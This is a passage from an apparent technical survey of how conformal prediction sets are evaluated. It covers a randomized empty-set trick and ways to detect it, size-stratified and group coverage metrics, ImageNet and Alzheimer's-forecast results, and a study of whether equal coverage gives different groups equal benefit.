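Coverage stayed at the target, and the average interval length fell on nine of the ten real datasets. In the simulation, the reduction at the 90% target was only about as large as its standard error, but the reduction at the 80% target was clear.

The real-data results depend heavily on the added errors, which were 10 units for BIKE and 20 for MEPS-19. The original intervals are only slightly longer than twice those amounts, so most of their length comes from a constant error that an analyst could remove by subtracting the average residual. The ImageNet version of the experiment is just as artificial. After Min and colleagues distorted the classifier's outputs, the RAPS sets for ResNet-50 contained about 302 labels per image, compared with 2.57 in the original ImageNet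 experiments. The trick reduced the 302 labels to 290.

The trick can't shorten sets that are already optimal. The optimal rule adds answers in order of decreasing probability, so each further point of coverage adds at least as much length as the one before, and the length per unit of coverage can't fall as coverage rises. When the trick works, the score can therefore be improved. In the simulation, two short intervals around the clumps would cover 90% with a combined length of about 6.6, a far larger saving than the trick's 1.2%.

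At a 90% target, p can't be below 0.9, so the trick can reduce the average size by at most 10%. That is too little to explain the tenfold difference between APS and RAPS on ImageNet, but it could account for gains of a few percent, like many of those reported in the experiments above.

Leaving empty sets out of the average is only a partial remedy. *Evidential Uncertainty Sets in Deep Classifiers Using Conformal Prediction* (2024) leaves them out because many empty sets can lower the average without any real gain in efficiency. Bob's average would then be five years. But when Min and colleagues replaced the empty sets with very short intervals, which such an average would still count, average length still fell on all ten datasets. In the ImageNet experiment, the trick also improved seven of the ten efficiency criteria that Vovk and colleagues had proposed.

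### Why conditional coverage does not expose the trick

The trick's random number does not depend on the input. If the original method has conditional coverage at every level, each input gets a set with 93.75% coverage 96% of the time, so its overall coverage is still 90%. Min and colleagues prove that the trick preserves conditional coverage in this way.

The trick can also make coverage more uniform when the original method lacks conditional coverage. In the BIKE data, coverage in the month where it was lowest rose from 82.6% to 85.7%. Running the original method at a higher level helps most where coverage was low, and this gain can exceed the loss from the empty sets. Lowering p from 1, which gives the original method, to 0.9 raises that level to 100%. The trick then becomes the trivial rule, which has perfect conditional coverage but produces useless sets.

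Random empty sets can also occur without manipulation. Angelopoulos and colleagues note that a perfect classifier with exactly 90% coverage at every input must return the correct label 90% of the time and an empty set otherwise. The version of Method B with an average size of 1.95 does this for easy inputs.

### Interval stability

To detect the trick, Min and colleagues propose running the method repeatedly on the same input with the same calibration data and measuring how much the size of the set varies. Their measure, *interval stability*, is the variance of the size, averaged over inputs:

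E[ Var( |C(X)| given X and the calibration data ) ].

A higher value of this measure means less stability, despite its name. Alice's value is zero because she always gives the same interval. Bob's is 5² × 0.75 × 0.25 = 4.7 squared years, or a standard deviation of about 2.2 years for each patient.

A nonzero value doesn't prove that a method uses the trick. Min and colleagues also tested localized conformal prediction, which scales each interval by an estimate of the local noise. They retrained that estimate for every run, and on all ten datasets the interval lengths varied between runs. On two datasets the measured value was higher than for the trick, though with large standard errors. This variation still matters, because a researcher could retrain the estimate several times and report only the run with the shortest intervals.

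A value of zero shows only that the set size doesn't vary between runs. Methods A and C both score zero, yet they cover only 80% of hard inputs. The measure also doesn't depend on which labels a set contains. If Method C picked the second label for an easy input at random on each run, the set would change but its size would stay at two.

The same trick works with a fixed rule instead of randomness. Suppose a hospital's software returns an empty set for every patient whose record number ends in 00, 25, 50 or 75, and uses the 93.75% level for everyone else. If record numbers are unrelated to the outcome, this rule has the same marginal coverage and average length as the random version with p = 0.96. With the constant-width intervals of the simulation, every patient gets the same interval on every run, so interval stability is zero. Local coverage is now zero for 4% of patients, but a test by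 group would reveal this only if the tester grouped patients by the last two digits of their record number.

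## Coverage at each set size and difficulty level

Sorting the patients by interval length reveals this software's failure. Intervals of length zero never contain the outcome, while the others contain it 93.75% of the time. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced this kind of check in their ImageNet study, and researchers now use it widely. It requires only the size of each prediction set and the true answer, not a list of patient groups.

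### Why every set size should have the target coverage

The analyst divides the possible set sizes into ranges, or strata, and computes the coverage among the test cases in each stratum. The *size-stratified coverage violation* (SSCV) is the largest deviation from the target:

SSCV = max over strata S of | coverage among cases with |C(X)| in S − (1−α) |.

If a rule makes no random choices, the size of its set depends only on the input. Grouping by size is then one way of grouping inputs, and the coverage of a group is the average local coverage within it:

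P( Z = 1 given |C(X)| in S ) = E[ p(X) given |C(X)| in S ].

If p(x) is 90% at almost every input, all these averages are 90% and SSCV is zero, apart from sampling error. A clearly positive SSCV therefore rules out exact conditional coverage. The weaker definition requires only p(x) ≥ 90%, which makes the averages at least 90%, so only an average below 90% counts against the rule.

| | Coverage at each set size | SSCV | Largest shortfall |
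|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 100% at size 1, 80% at size 2 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Method B | 100% at size 1, 90% at size 3 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Method C | 90% at size 2 | 0 | 0 |

Method C has the best SSCV, although it covers only 80% of hard inputs. All of its sets contain two labels, so they form a single stratum whose coverage equals the marginal coverage. Methods A and B have the same SSCV because the absolute value penalizes Method B for always including a label that is certain as much as it penalizes Method A for missing one hard input in five. Reporting the shortfall separately distinguishes A from B, but it doesn't reveal Method C's low coverage of hard inputs.

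Grouping by set size can also reveal failures that a grouping the analyst chose would miss. In the modified population, where half of the hard inputs have five equally likely labels, Method B passes a comparison of hard and easy inputs, but its 80% coverage on the other hard inputs shows up at size 2.

Coverage by size is also useful to people who receive the sets, because they can see each set's size. A hospital that uses Method A can tell its doctors that a two-label set contains the right diagnosis 80% of the time. Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest aiming for at least 90% coverage at every set size as a goal in its own right for problems like photo classification, where the input practically determines the label.

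### The LAC and APS scores

Researchers call Method A's score, one minus the label's probability, *LAC*, after the least ambiguous set-valued classifiers of Sadinle and colleagues.

Romano, Sesia and Candès designed the APS score in *Classification with Valid and Adaptive Coverage* (2020) to make coverage more even than LAC does. It tends to achieve this even when the label probabilities are only estimates, as *Optimal Conformal Prediction under Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) notes. The full definition of the score includes a random term:

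s(x, y) = ρ(x, y) + u · p̂(y|x).

Here p̂(y|x) is the model's probability for label y, ρ(x, y) is the total probability of all labels that the model ranks above y, and u is a random number between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each input. The LAC score depends only on the candidate label's own probability, whereas the APS score depends on the total probability of the labels ranked above it.

In the five-label problem, the certain label of an easy input scores u, which is uniform between 0 and 1. For a hard input, the true label scores between 0 and 0.5 with probability 0.5, between 0.5 and 0.8 with probability 0.3, and so on, so its score is also uniform between 0 and 1. Because the true label's score has the same distribution at every input, a threshold of 0.9 gives exactly 90% coverage at every input. Hard inputs get three labels, while easy inputs get their certain label 90% of the time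 and an empty set otherwise. This is the version of Method B with an average size of 1.95, and no rule with 90% coverage at every input has a smaller average size. Angelopoulos and Bates modify APS so that it never returns an empty set, which gives the original Method B.

The random term u is essential here. If u were always 1, the true label of every easy input would score 1, so the threshold would have to rise to 1 to reach 90% coverage. Every hard input would then get all five labels.

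### Random set sizes break the implication

With a random term, set size no longer depends on the input alone, so exact conditional coverage no longer implies the target coverage at every size. Suppose every input has two equally likely labels. APS with the true probabilities then always includes one label and adds the other when 0.5 + 0.5u ≤ 0.9, which happens 80% of the time. Local coverage is 0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 50% = 90% at every input. But two-label sets have 100% coverage and one-label sets have only 50%, which is 40 points below the target, so SSCV is 0.4.

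The trivial rule, which returns everything or nothing, has an SSCV of 0.9 for the same reason. The high value is helpful here because the rule's sets are useless. An analyst can restore a valid test of conditional coverage by grouping inputs by their expected set size, averaged over u. The expected size depends only on the input, so the argument above applies again.

Angelopoulos and colleagues used randomized sets on ImageNet. The table shows their results for the ResNet-152 classifier on 20,000 images, for APS and for RAPS with a penalty of 0.1 for each label beyond the fifth. Both methods have 90% marginal coverage.

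| Set size | Images, APS | Coverage, APS | Images, RAPS | Coverage, RAPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 11,627 | 88% | 10,476 | 92% |
| 2 to 3 | 3,687 | 91% | 3,845 | 93% |
| 4 to 6 | 1,239 | 91% | 4,221 | 89% |
| 7 to 10 | 688 | 93% | 1,436 | 71% |
| 11 to 100 | 2,207 | 94% | 22 | 59% |
| 101 to 1,000 | 552 | 97% | 0 | – |

The random term could explain some of the difference between 88% and 91% for small APS sets, since it produces the same pattern in the two-label example. It can't explain the 97% for sets of more than 100 labels, because it changes a set by at most one label, which hardly matters at that size. Sampling error is also too small to explain it, since the standard error with 552 images is about 1.3 points. APS therefore covers the images with the largest sets more often than the target. RAPS with this penalty cuts off the large sets, and its coverage falls to 71% for sets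 of seven to ten labels. Much lighter penalties gave more even coverage.

Angelopoulos and colleagues therefore chose the penalty that minimized SSCV on separate tuning data. Across nine classifiers, SSCV on the test images was then 0.023 to 0.060 for RAPS, compared with 0.050 to 0.086 for APS and 0.131 to 0.217 for LAC. But LAC produced much smaller sets than APS, with an average of 1.76 labels for ResNet-152 compared with 10.4.

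### Correlation between size and coverage

To use strata, the analyst must choose cut-off points. In *Improving Conditional Coverage via Orthogonal Quantile Regression*, Feldman, Bates and Romano (2021) avoid this by measuring how strongly the coverage indicator Z depends on the interval length L. They prove that if a fixed rule covers with probability exactly 1−α at every input, then Z and L are independent. As with SSCV, this is because the length is a function of the input, and the input carries no information about Z.

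The simpler of their two measures is the absolute value of Pearson's correlation:

| Cov(L, Z) | / √( Var(L) Var(Z) ).

When L is the number of labels, Method A has a covariance of −0.05 and standard deviations of 0.5 and 0.3, so the measure is 0.33. The measure is 0.23 for Method B because it covers easy inputs more often than hard ones. For Method C, L has zero variance, so the correlation is undefined, but software may report it as zero, which is also the value for a perfect rule.

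Correlation detects only linear relationships. If sets of one, two and three labels are equally common and contain the true label 85%, 100% and 85% of the time, coverage depends on set size. But the correlation between them is zero, because coverage rises from one label to two and then falls by the same amount from two to three.

The *Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion* (HSIC) detects such patterns too. Two variables are independent exactly when every bounded continuous function of one is uncorrelated with every such function of the other. Nobody can check all these functions one by one, but HSIC combines enough of them into a single number that is zero only under independence. Since Z takes only two values, HSIC simplifies here, up to a constant factor, to

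E[ k(L, L′) (Z − μ)(Z′ − μ) ],

where (L, Z) and (L′, Z′) come from two independent test cases and μ is the marginal coverage. The kernel k measures how similar the two lengths are, for example k(L, L′) = exp(−(L − L′)²/(2σ²)) for some chosen width σ. The product (Z − μ)(Z′ − μ) is positive when the rule covers both cases or misses both. If coverage varies with length, cases of similar length tend to deviate from μ in the same direction, so the weighted average is positive. Feldman and colleagues report its square root, which makes small values easier to see.

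If k is 1 for equal sizes and 0 otherwise, the expression becomes the sum over sizes of

(share of cases with that size)² × (coverage at that size − μ)².

HSIC combines the deviations at all sizes, while SSCV uses only the largest deviation. HSIC gives little weight to rare sizes, which makes it less sensitive to noise but also less likely to reveal a serious failure among a few very large sets. Both dependence measures compare coverage with μ instead of the target. A rule that covers 60% at every length would get a perfect score, so analysts need to report marginal coverage as well.

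Feldman and colleagues also added the correlation as a penalty when training neural networks to predict intervals. In a simulation where a noisier minority made up 20% of the cases, the intervals from a network trained without the penalty covered 80% of the majority and 66% of the minority. With the penalty, they covered 87% of the majority and 83% of the minority. The minority's intervals became about 40% longer, while the majority's hardly changed.

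On nine real datasets, with intervals calibrated to 90% marginal coverage, the penalty lowered the correlation every time, by 14% to 77%. That is weak evidence of better conditional coverage, since the network was trained to lower it. HSIC, which the training did not target, fell on eight datasets and rose by 80% on the ninth. The intervals became longer on all nine. On data about naval propulsion systems, they became almost three times as long. The correlation there fell by 77%, but the gap between overall coverage and coverage in the worst region a search found widened by 77%.

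Neither dependence measure can detect uneven coverage if all sets have the same size. Braun and colleagues point out that the absolute error score produces such sets. In their simulation of these intervals, size-stratified coverage, correlation and HSIC all failed to reveal a large violation of conditional coverage.

### Bins of equal size, sorted by difficulty

Size strata often contain very different numbers of cases. Coverage measured on the 22 RAPS sets of more than ten labels in the table above has a standard error of about 6 points even if their true coverage is 90%, and SSCV takes the largest deviation from the target in any stratum, however small. A related measure, ESCV, makes this problem worse by treating every set size as its own stratum. If a size occurs once and the set misses the true label, coverage at that size is zero. Sooyong Jang and Insup Lee, in *Quantifying and Improving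 Adaptivity in Conformal Prediction through Input Transformations*, report a median ESCV of exactly 0.900 for LAC, APS and RAPS with the ResNet-18 classifier, the largest possible shortfall from a 90% target. Large strata have the opposite problem, because a stratum that contains most of the cases has nearly the marginal coverage however much coverage varies within it.

Jang and Lee instead sort images by how much the classifier's output changes when they add a little random noise to the image. The ease of an image x is

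E(x) = (1/L) Σ sim( f(x), f(x + δₗ) ),

where f(x) is the classifier's output, δ₁, …, δ_L are L draws of Gaussian noise, and sim is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two outputs have the same proportions. They then cut the sorted images into B bins of equal size and compute two measures.

*T-CV* is the largest deviation from target coverage in any ease bin, as SSCV is in any set-size bin. Ease depends on the image and the added noise but not on the true label or the rule's random number. Exact conditional coverage therefore implies target coverage in every ease bin, even for randomized sets.

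*T-SS* measures whether set size grows with difficulty. For each bin, the analyst computes the average set size and the average rank of the true label in the classifier's ordering, where rank 1 means the top guess is correct. The analyst then fits a straight line that predicts average size from average rank. T-SS is the share of the variation in average size that the line explains, with a minus sign if harder bins get smaller sets.

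The paper's main experiments use 50 bins of 400 ImageNet images each, and the results are medians over 100 random splits. The table shows averages over nine classifiers at a 90% coverage target. O-LAC, the paper's own method, gives each difficulty bin a separate LAC threshold.

| | T-CV | T-SS |
|---|---|---|
| LAC | 0.304 | 0.543 |
| APS | 0.065 | 0.640 |
| RAPS | 0.155 | 0.616 |
| O-LAC | 0.050 | 0.737 |

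A T-CV of 0.304 means that coverage in the worst bin is only about 60%. The APS value is much closer to perfect than it looks. With 400 images per bin, even a rule that covers exactly 90% in every bin would have a median T-CV of about 0.037, because T-CV is the largest of 50 random deviations. With 100 bins, that median rises to about 0.057, and the average for APS rises to 0.078. T-CV values are therefore comparable only when the number of bins and the number of test images are the same. O-LAC's value is low partly because the method calibrates on the same kind of bins that T-CV uses.

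The results at an 80% target show that SSCV can miss large coverage gaps in real data. For five of the classifiers, LAC had a nearly perfect SSCV of at most 0.003 but a T-CV between 0.59 and 0.79. These classifiers are right for 84% to 89% of images, more than the target requires, so LAC returns some empty sets, and its average set size is between 0.85 and 0.90 labels. If the lowest stratum combines sizes 0 and 1, as in the ImageNet table above, nearly every image falls into it. A T-CV of 0.79 means that coverage is only about 1% in the worst bin, where the empty sets are concentrated. T-SS was negative for all five classifiers because the hardest images got the smallest sets.

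T-CV can also detect failures when all sets have the same size, provided that the bins separate the inputs that differ in coverage. If the noise changes the classifier's output more for hard inputs than for easy ones, Method C covers 100% in the easy bins and 80% in the hard ones, which gives a T-CV of 0.10. But ease measures how stable the output is rather than how uncertain it is, so a hard input counts as easy if the classifier assigns it probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and so on both before and after the noise. If all hard inputs are like this, the bins mix easy and hard inputs, and T-CV misses the failure. On ImageNet, the average rank of the true label generally falls as ease rises, so sorting by ease does capture difficulty there.

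### Larger sets for harder inputs

Jang and Lee tested T-SS by checking how well it tracks their definition of adaptivity, which is that the harder of two groups has the larger average set. They combined nine classifiers with four methods: LAC, APS, RAPS and SAPS. For each of the 36 pairs, they ran 1,000 trials with 2,000 images each. In every trial, they drew groups of 100 images 10,000 times and recorded how often the harder group had the larger average set. They then calculated how closely each of five measures tracked this frequency across trials. T-SS tracked it most closely for 24 pairs, *Deficit* (which counts how many more labels a set would need to reach the true one) for the other 12, and SSCV for none.

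This experiment favors T-SS because Jang and Lee measure the difficulty of a group by the average rank of the true label, which T-SS also uses. SSCV measures coverage and was not designed to track that rank. The trials for each pair differ only in which images they include, so they show that T-SS follows small chance changes in the behavior of one method, not that it ranks different methods correctly.

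Larger sets for harder inputs don't guarantee adequate coverage either. With bins that separate the easy and hard halves, the average rank is 1 for easy inputs and 1.84 for hard ones, and set size rises with rank in both Method A and Method B. Two such points always lie on a straight line, so T-SS is 1 for both methods. T-SS can't show that two labels are too few for a hard input and three are enough.

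The smallest sets that achieve 90% conditional coverage at every input can be smaller for inputs whose true label has a higher average rank. Suppose an input has a top label with probability 0.9 and 100 other labels that share the remaining 0.1 equally. The average rank of its true label is about 6, but the top label alone gives 90% coverage. An input with four equally likely labels has an average rank of only 2.5 but needs all four labels to reach 90%.

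T-SS also depends on the classifier. For O-LAC, it falls from 0.926 with ResNet-18, which classifies 70% of images correctly, to 0.627 with ViT-H-14, which classifies 89% correctly. Jang and Lee suspect that it falls because more bins have an average rank close to 1 with a more accurate classifier, which leaves little variation in difficulty for set size to reflect. They recommend T-SS for comparing methods that use the same classifier.

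### Grouping by the rank of the true label

An older check groups images by the rank of their true label and computes coverage in each group. Angelopoulos and colleagues did this for ResNet-152 at a 90% target.

| Rank of the true label | Images | Coverage, LAC | Coverage, APS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15,668 | 100% | 95% |
| 2 to 3 | 2,578 | 81% | 78% |
| 4 to 6 | 717 | 23% | 68% |
| 7 to 10 | 334 | 0% | 63% |
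| 11 to 100 | 622 | 0% | 55% |
| 101 to 1,000 | 81 | 0% | 23% |

Even a rule with perfect conditional coverage can produce figures like these, though they look like severe violations. The rank depends on the true label as well as the image, so grouping by rank selects cases partly by their outcome. In the five-label problem, Method B has 90% coverage at every input, yet it covers all cases in which the true label has rank 1, 2 or 3 and none in which it has rank 4 or 5. Braun and colleagues give a similar example for numerical answers, in which an interval that leaves out the extreme 10% of a normal distribution has zero coverage among those outcomes. The trivial rule, by contrast, covers exactly 90% at every rank.

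The table still shows how often each method's sets contain the true label when the classifier's top guess is wrong, which matters to a doctor who uses the set as a second opinion. In the five-label problem, the top guess is wrong for 25% of inputs. Method A's sets contain the true label in 60% of those cases and Method B's in 80%. These rates should not be judged against 90%, because no one can tell beforehand from a patient's record whether the top guess will be wrong.

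T-SS uses the same ranks but avoids this problem because the analyst forms the bins without looking at the true labels. The average rank within a bin then describes how hard that kind of image usually is, rather than how a single case turned out.

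## Coverage within groups chosen in advance

Set size and difficulty both depend on the model. A hospital also wants to know how its rule performs for groups it can name, such as patients over 80 or patients with a particular disease. For each group g, the analyst computes the share of its test cases that the rule covers:

ĉ_g = (number of covered cases in g) / (number of cases in g).

What this number reveals about conditional coverage depends on whether the groups come from the inputs or from the true answers.

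### Groups of inputs and groups of answers

| Groups formed by | Conditions on | Does conditional coverage imply the target in every group? |
|---|---|---|
| A feature, such as age or sex | The input | Yes |
| Clusters of similar inputs | The input | Yes |
| The true class | The answer | No |
| Clusters of classes | The answer | No |
| A feature and the true answer together | Both | No |

*Feature-stratified coverage* is measured within groups defined by a feature, such as age bands. If no suitable feature is available, an algorithm such as k-means can group nearby inputs into clusters. Either way, the group depends only on the input, so coverage clearly below 90% in any group refutes conditional coverage, as it does when inputs are grouped by set size.

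*Class-conditional coverage* is the probability that the set contains the true label, given that this label is y:

P( Y ∈ C(X) | Y = y ).

A rule can have conditional coverage and still never cover one class. Suppose the five labels rank in the same order of probability for every hard input, and the least likely one never occurs among easy inputs. Method B returns only the top three labels for hard inputs, so it never covers that class. Conversely, suppose each label takes each rank equally often. By symmetry, Method A then covers every class 90% of the time, although it covers only 80% of hard inputs.

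Class coverage still matters for its own sake, for example when a rare class is a serious disease. It can also vary widely between classes. In *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes* (2023), Ding, Angelopoulos and colleagues measured 89.8% coverage overall on ImageNet photographs, but 50.8% for water jugs and 99.2% for flamingos. They also argue that class coverage is a more natural aim than local coverage for photographs, because the input determines the label and so local coverage can only be 0 or 1.

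*Equal opportunity of coverage* conditions on both a feature and the outcome, for example by comparing coverage for men and women with the same outcome. *Equal Opportunity of Coverage in Fair Regression* (2023) introduces this criterion and finds it generally incompatible with equal coverage of the groups as a whole.

### The worst group and the average gap

Analysts usually reduce the list of group coverages to one number. The simplest is the coverage of the worst group. Another is the *coverage gap*, or CovGap, which Ding and colleagues used for classes and others have since applied to groups of inputs. With G groups, it is

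CovGap = (1/G) Σ |ĉ_g − (1−α)|.

CovGap counts every group equally, however small. Braun and colleagues define a weighted version that multiplies each group's deviation by its share of the test cases. Suppose patients under 25 are 5% of the population and have 50% coverage, while the other patients have 92.1%. Marginal coverage is then 90%, CovGap is 0.21 and the weighted version is 0.04. The weighted version describes the typical patient better, but it makes a severe failure in a small group look minor.

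With the easy and hard halves as groups, the three methods score as follows.

| | Easy group | Hard group | CovGap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 100% | 80% | 0.10 |
| Method B | 100% | 90% | 0.05 |
| Method C | 100% | 80% | 0.10 |

Method C has a coverage gap in these groups, although it had none when examples were sorted by set size. As with SSCV, Method B's gap comes entirely from overcoverage. A rule that returned every label would also have a CovGap of 0.10, and the trivial rule would have a CovGap of zero, so CovGap should also be reported with a measure of set size.

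### How many test cases each group needs

The standard error of a group's measured coverage is √(0.9 × 0.1/m), or 0.3/√m, if its true coverage is 90% and it has m independent test cases. A margin of 2 points at 95% confidence requires

m = (1.96 × 0.3 / 0.02)² ≈ 860.

Ten groups of this size take 8,600 labelled cases, and ImageNet's thousand classes would take 860,000.

With fewer cases, CovGap makes a rule with exactly 90% coverage in every group look flawed. Chance moves each ĉ_g away from 90%, and the absolute value keeps upward and downward deviations from canceling. The average absolute deviation of a normal variable is √(2/π), or about 0.80, times its standard deviation, so the expected CovGap of such a rule is about 0.24/√m. Chance distorts the worst-group figure even more, because that figure reports only the group with the worst result.

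| Test cases per group | 95% margin for one group | Expected CovGap under perfect coverage | Expected coverage in the worst of ten groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 8.3 points | 0.034 | 83% |
| 200 | 4.2 points | 0.017 | 87% |
| 500 | 2.6 points | 0.011 | 88% |
| 860 | 2.0 points | 0.008 | 88% |
| 5,000 | 0.8 points | 0.003 | 89% |

A CovGap of 0.03 is therefore unremarkable with 50 cases per group, but with 500 it is strong evidence of a problem, provided there are more than a few groups. If a paper reports CovGap without the group sizes, readers cannot tell whether the value indicates a problem.

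Calibrating each group separately adds a second source of noise. A class with ten calibration cases gets the largest of its ten scores as its threshold, and its true coverage then follows a Beta(10, 1) distribution. Ding and colleagues calculate that such a class has a 10.7% chance of coverage below 80%. Among a thousand such classes, about a hundred will fall below that level. On average, a class's true coverage differs from 90% by about 6.6 points, before any noise from the test set.

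The table shows this effect in their ImageNet results, giving CovGap in percentage points and average set size for the LAC score, which is one minus the label's probability. The clustered method sets one threshold for each cluster of classes with similar score distributions.

| Calibration cases per class, on average | One threshold | One threshold per class | One threshold per cluster of classes |
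|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.2 (1.9 labels) | 7.7 (354.4 labels) | 4.9 (2.5 labels) |
| 20 | 5.2 (1.9 labels) | 5.4 (23.0 labels) | 3.9 (2.7 labels) |
| 50 | 5.3 (1.9 labels) | 3.4 (5.1 labels) | 3.1 (2.6 labels) |
| 75 | 5.2 (1.9 labels) | 2.8 (4.2 labels) | 2.8 (2.7 labels) |

With ten cases per class, separate thresholds made class coverage less even than a single threshold did. They also produced sets of 354 labels, because any class with fewer than nine calibration cases gets an infinite threshold and goes into every set. Clustering reduces both problems by pooling data from several classes. Ding and colleagues prove that each class has coverage of at least 1−α−ε if no two classes in its cluster have score distributions that differ by more than ε at any threshold. They aimed to keep at least 250 test images per class, so chance in the test set alone could produce a CovGap of up to about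 1.5 points, and the best values in the table are closer to perfect than they look.

### Groups that mix easy and hard inputs

More test data does not reveal differences in coverage if each group has the same mix of well-covered and poorly covered inputs. Suppose a hospital uses Method A and compares coverage for men and women. If a share h of a group's inputs are hard, the group's coverage is 100% − 20% × h.

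| Hard inputs in each group | Coverage | CovGap |
|---|---|---|
| 100% and 0% | 80% and 100% | 0.10 |
| 75% and 25% | 85% and 95% | 0.05 |
| 60% and 40% | 88% and 92% | 0.02 |
| 50% and 50% | 90% and 90% | 0 |

If half of the men and half of the women are hard cases, Method A passes the comparison however many patients are tested, even though every hard case has 80% coverage. Apart from sampling noise, the weighted CovGap cannot exceed the average of |p(x) − 0.9| over all inputs, because high and low local coverage within a group can cancel. For Method A, that average is 0.10.

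Mixing cases with different coverage in one group makes the measured gap too small, while sampling noise makes it too large. An analyst with 10,000 test cases can form ten groups of 1,000, with an expected noise of 0.008, or 200 groups of 50, which reduces mixing but raises the expected noise to 0.034.

The two errors can hide a failure completely. Braun and colleagues simulated inputs with eight measurements, of which only the first affected the noise in the answer. They compared constant-width intervals, whose local coverage was off target by 9.8 points on average, with intervals that had exactly 90% coverage everywhere. On 1,500 test cases grouped by k-means, the CovGap was 0.016 for the constant-width intervals and 0.014 for the exact ones. Coverage in the worst cluster was 86.8% and 88.1%, respectively. Both CovGaps are about what chance alone would produce with 200 to 300 cases per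 cluster. The clustering gave all eight measurements equal weight, so clusters mixed noisy and quiet inputs.

Naming groups in advance therefore works best when someone knows which inputs are likely to be hard. In medicine, doctors often do.

### An audit of Alzheimer's forecasts

In *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?*, Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited models that forecast how Alzheimer's disease will progress. A model uses data from one visit to predict a patient's biomarkers and cognitive scores 12, 24 and 48 months later. A conformal band surrounds the forecast, and a later visit counts as covered only if the band contains every measurement from that visit.

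The audit used 400 patients from the ADNI study and 658 from the OASIS-3 study, with two forecasting models and coverage targets of 90% and 95%. Before looking at coverage, the researchers picked one high-risk group for each of nine attributes, such as patients with two copies of the gene variant APOE4. For sex, which has no obvious high-risk group, they picked men. OASIS-3 lacked one attribute, which left 17 pairs of study and attribute, or 68 combinations across the two models and two targets.

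In 57 of the 68 combinations, coverage in the high-risk group was more than one percentage point below the target, while marginal coverage met the target. The paper's abstract attributes all 57 failures to bands calibrated on the whole population, but its detailed results suggest that 57 is the number of combinations in which at least one of two standard methods failed. Calibrating on the whole population undercovered 44% of the high-risk groups, and calibrating each group separately undercovered 71%.

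The table shows six of the ADNI groups for one of the two models, with a 90% coverage target. The last column shows the researchers' repair.

| Group | Test visits | One threshold for all | Separate thresholds | Separate thresholds, pooled data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of APOE4 | 45 | 86.7% | 55.6% | 91.1% |
| High dementia rating | 40 | 82.5% | 77.5% | 90.0% |
| Low cognitive test score | 45 | 88.9% | 71.1% | 88.9% |
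| Aged 80 or over | 103 | 85.4% | 89.3% | 93.2% |
| Non-white | 81 | 95.1% | 81.5% | 95.1% |
| Male | 277 | 90.6% | 92.4% | 91.0% |

The count of 57 is weak evidence by itself because the groups are so small. If a group of 45 independent visits had exactly 90% coverage, its measured coverage would still be below 89% about 47% of the time. The count includes a combination if either method fails, which raises that chance further.

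With the population-wide band, coverage of groups with high genetic or clinical risk was 6.1 points below target on average (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 8.9). For groups based on sex, age, education or race, the average deficit was 0.0 points (−1.9 to 1.7), though some of these groups still fell short, including patients aged 80 or over, by about 5 points. The deficit in the high-risk groups also varies a lot. For the model in the table, it averages only about 2 points in ADNI over both targets, so most of the 6.1 points must come from the other model or the other study.

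Zhong and colleagues identify two causes. The first is that the population-wide threshold is too low for groups with unusually large errors. This is Method A's problem, and more data does not fix it. The second is that separate thresholds, which solve the first problem, leave very few calibration cases, typically about 17 visits per group and time horizon. When a group had too few cases for a finite threshold, the researchers used its largest score as the threshold instead of giving an infinite band. Average coverage with n cases is then n/(n+1), or 83% with five. This explains why separate calibration lowered coverage from 95.1% to 81.5% among non-white patients, whose coverage had been adequate.

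The repair keeps separate thresholds but pools calibration scores across ten splits of the data, which raises the typical count from 17 to 78. It also keeps each group's threshold at or above the population-wide one. Coverage reached the target, within a percentage point, for 91% of the high-risk groups. The repair widened the bands where errors were large. For patients with a high dementia rating, they were 2.1 times as wide as a pooled population-wide band. Patients with both a high dementia rating and the APOE4 variant had only about 12 calibration visits, and their coverage stayed near 91%, below the 95% target.

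### Do people benefit equally from equal coverage?

The repair gives the sickest patients reliable bands that tell their doctors less. Researchers disagree about whether this is fair.

In *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2025) tested how much prediction sets help people label examples from different groups. They recruited 600 participants for three tasks: naming a person's occupation from a photograph shown for one second (FACET), naming an occupation from a short biography (BiosBias), and recognizing an emotion from a voice recording (RAVDESS). They grouped the examples by the age or gender of the person in the photograph, biography or recording. Of the 200 participants in each task, 50 worked without help and the other 150 saw prediction sets, with 50 assigned to each of three methods. Each participant answered 50 questions, choosing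 one label for each.

The researchers measured benefit as the odds of a correct answer with prediction sets divided by the odds without them. The last column of the table gives the largest group benefit divided by the smallest, so 1 means equal benefit. "Fixed average size" uses one probability threshold, chosen to give a certain average number of labels per set.

| Task | Method | Largest coverage gap between groups | Largest size gap between groups | Ratio of benefits |
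|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACET | Fixed average size | 5.8 points | 1.10 labels | 1.11 |
| FACET | One conformal threshold | 11.4 points | 0.75 labels | 1.26 |
| FACET | Separate thresholds | 2.6 points | 3.16 labels | 1.51 |
| BiosBias | Fixed average size | 3.3 points | 0.01 labels | 1.34 |
| BiosBias | One conformal threshold | 2.7 points | 0.03 labels | 1.12 |
| BiosBias | Separate thresholds | 0.0 points | 0.43 labels | 1.33 |
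| RAVDESS | Fixed average size | 2.8 points | 0.12 labels | 1.02 |
| RAVDESS | One conformal threshold | 3.9 points | 0.07 labels | 1.01 |
| RAVDESS | Separate thresholds | 0.6 points | 0.71 labels | 1.28 |

Separate thresholds equalize coverage, but in all three tasks they led to less equal benefits than a single conformal threshold. Some groups even did worse than with no help at all. For photographs of older people, the odds of a correct answer were 8% higher than with no help when sets came from a single threshold, but 9% lower when they came from separate thresholds. Cresswell and colleagues attribute this to set size, because a group that is hard for the model needs larger sets to reach 90% coverage, and larger sets help people less. They recommend equalizing the average set size across groups instead.

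Their evidence against equal coverage is stronger than their evidence for equal size. On BiosBias, the sets with a fixed average size were almost exactly the same size for men and women, but the benefits were as unequal as with separate thresholds. Several estimates for single groups, including both for older people, were also not statistically significant.

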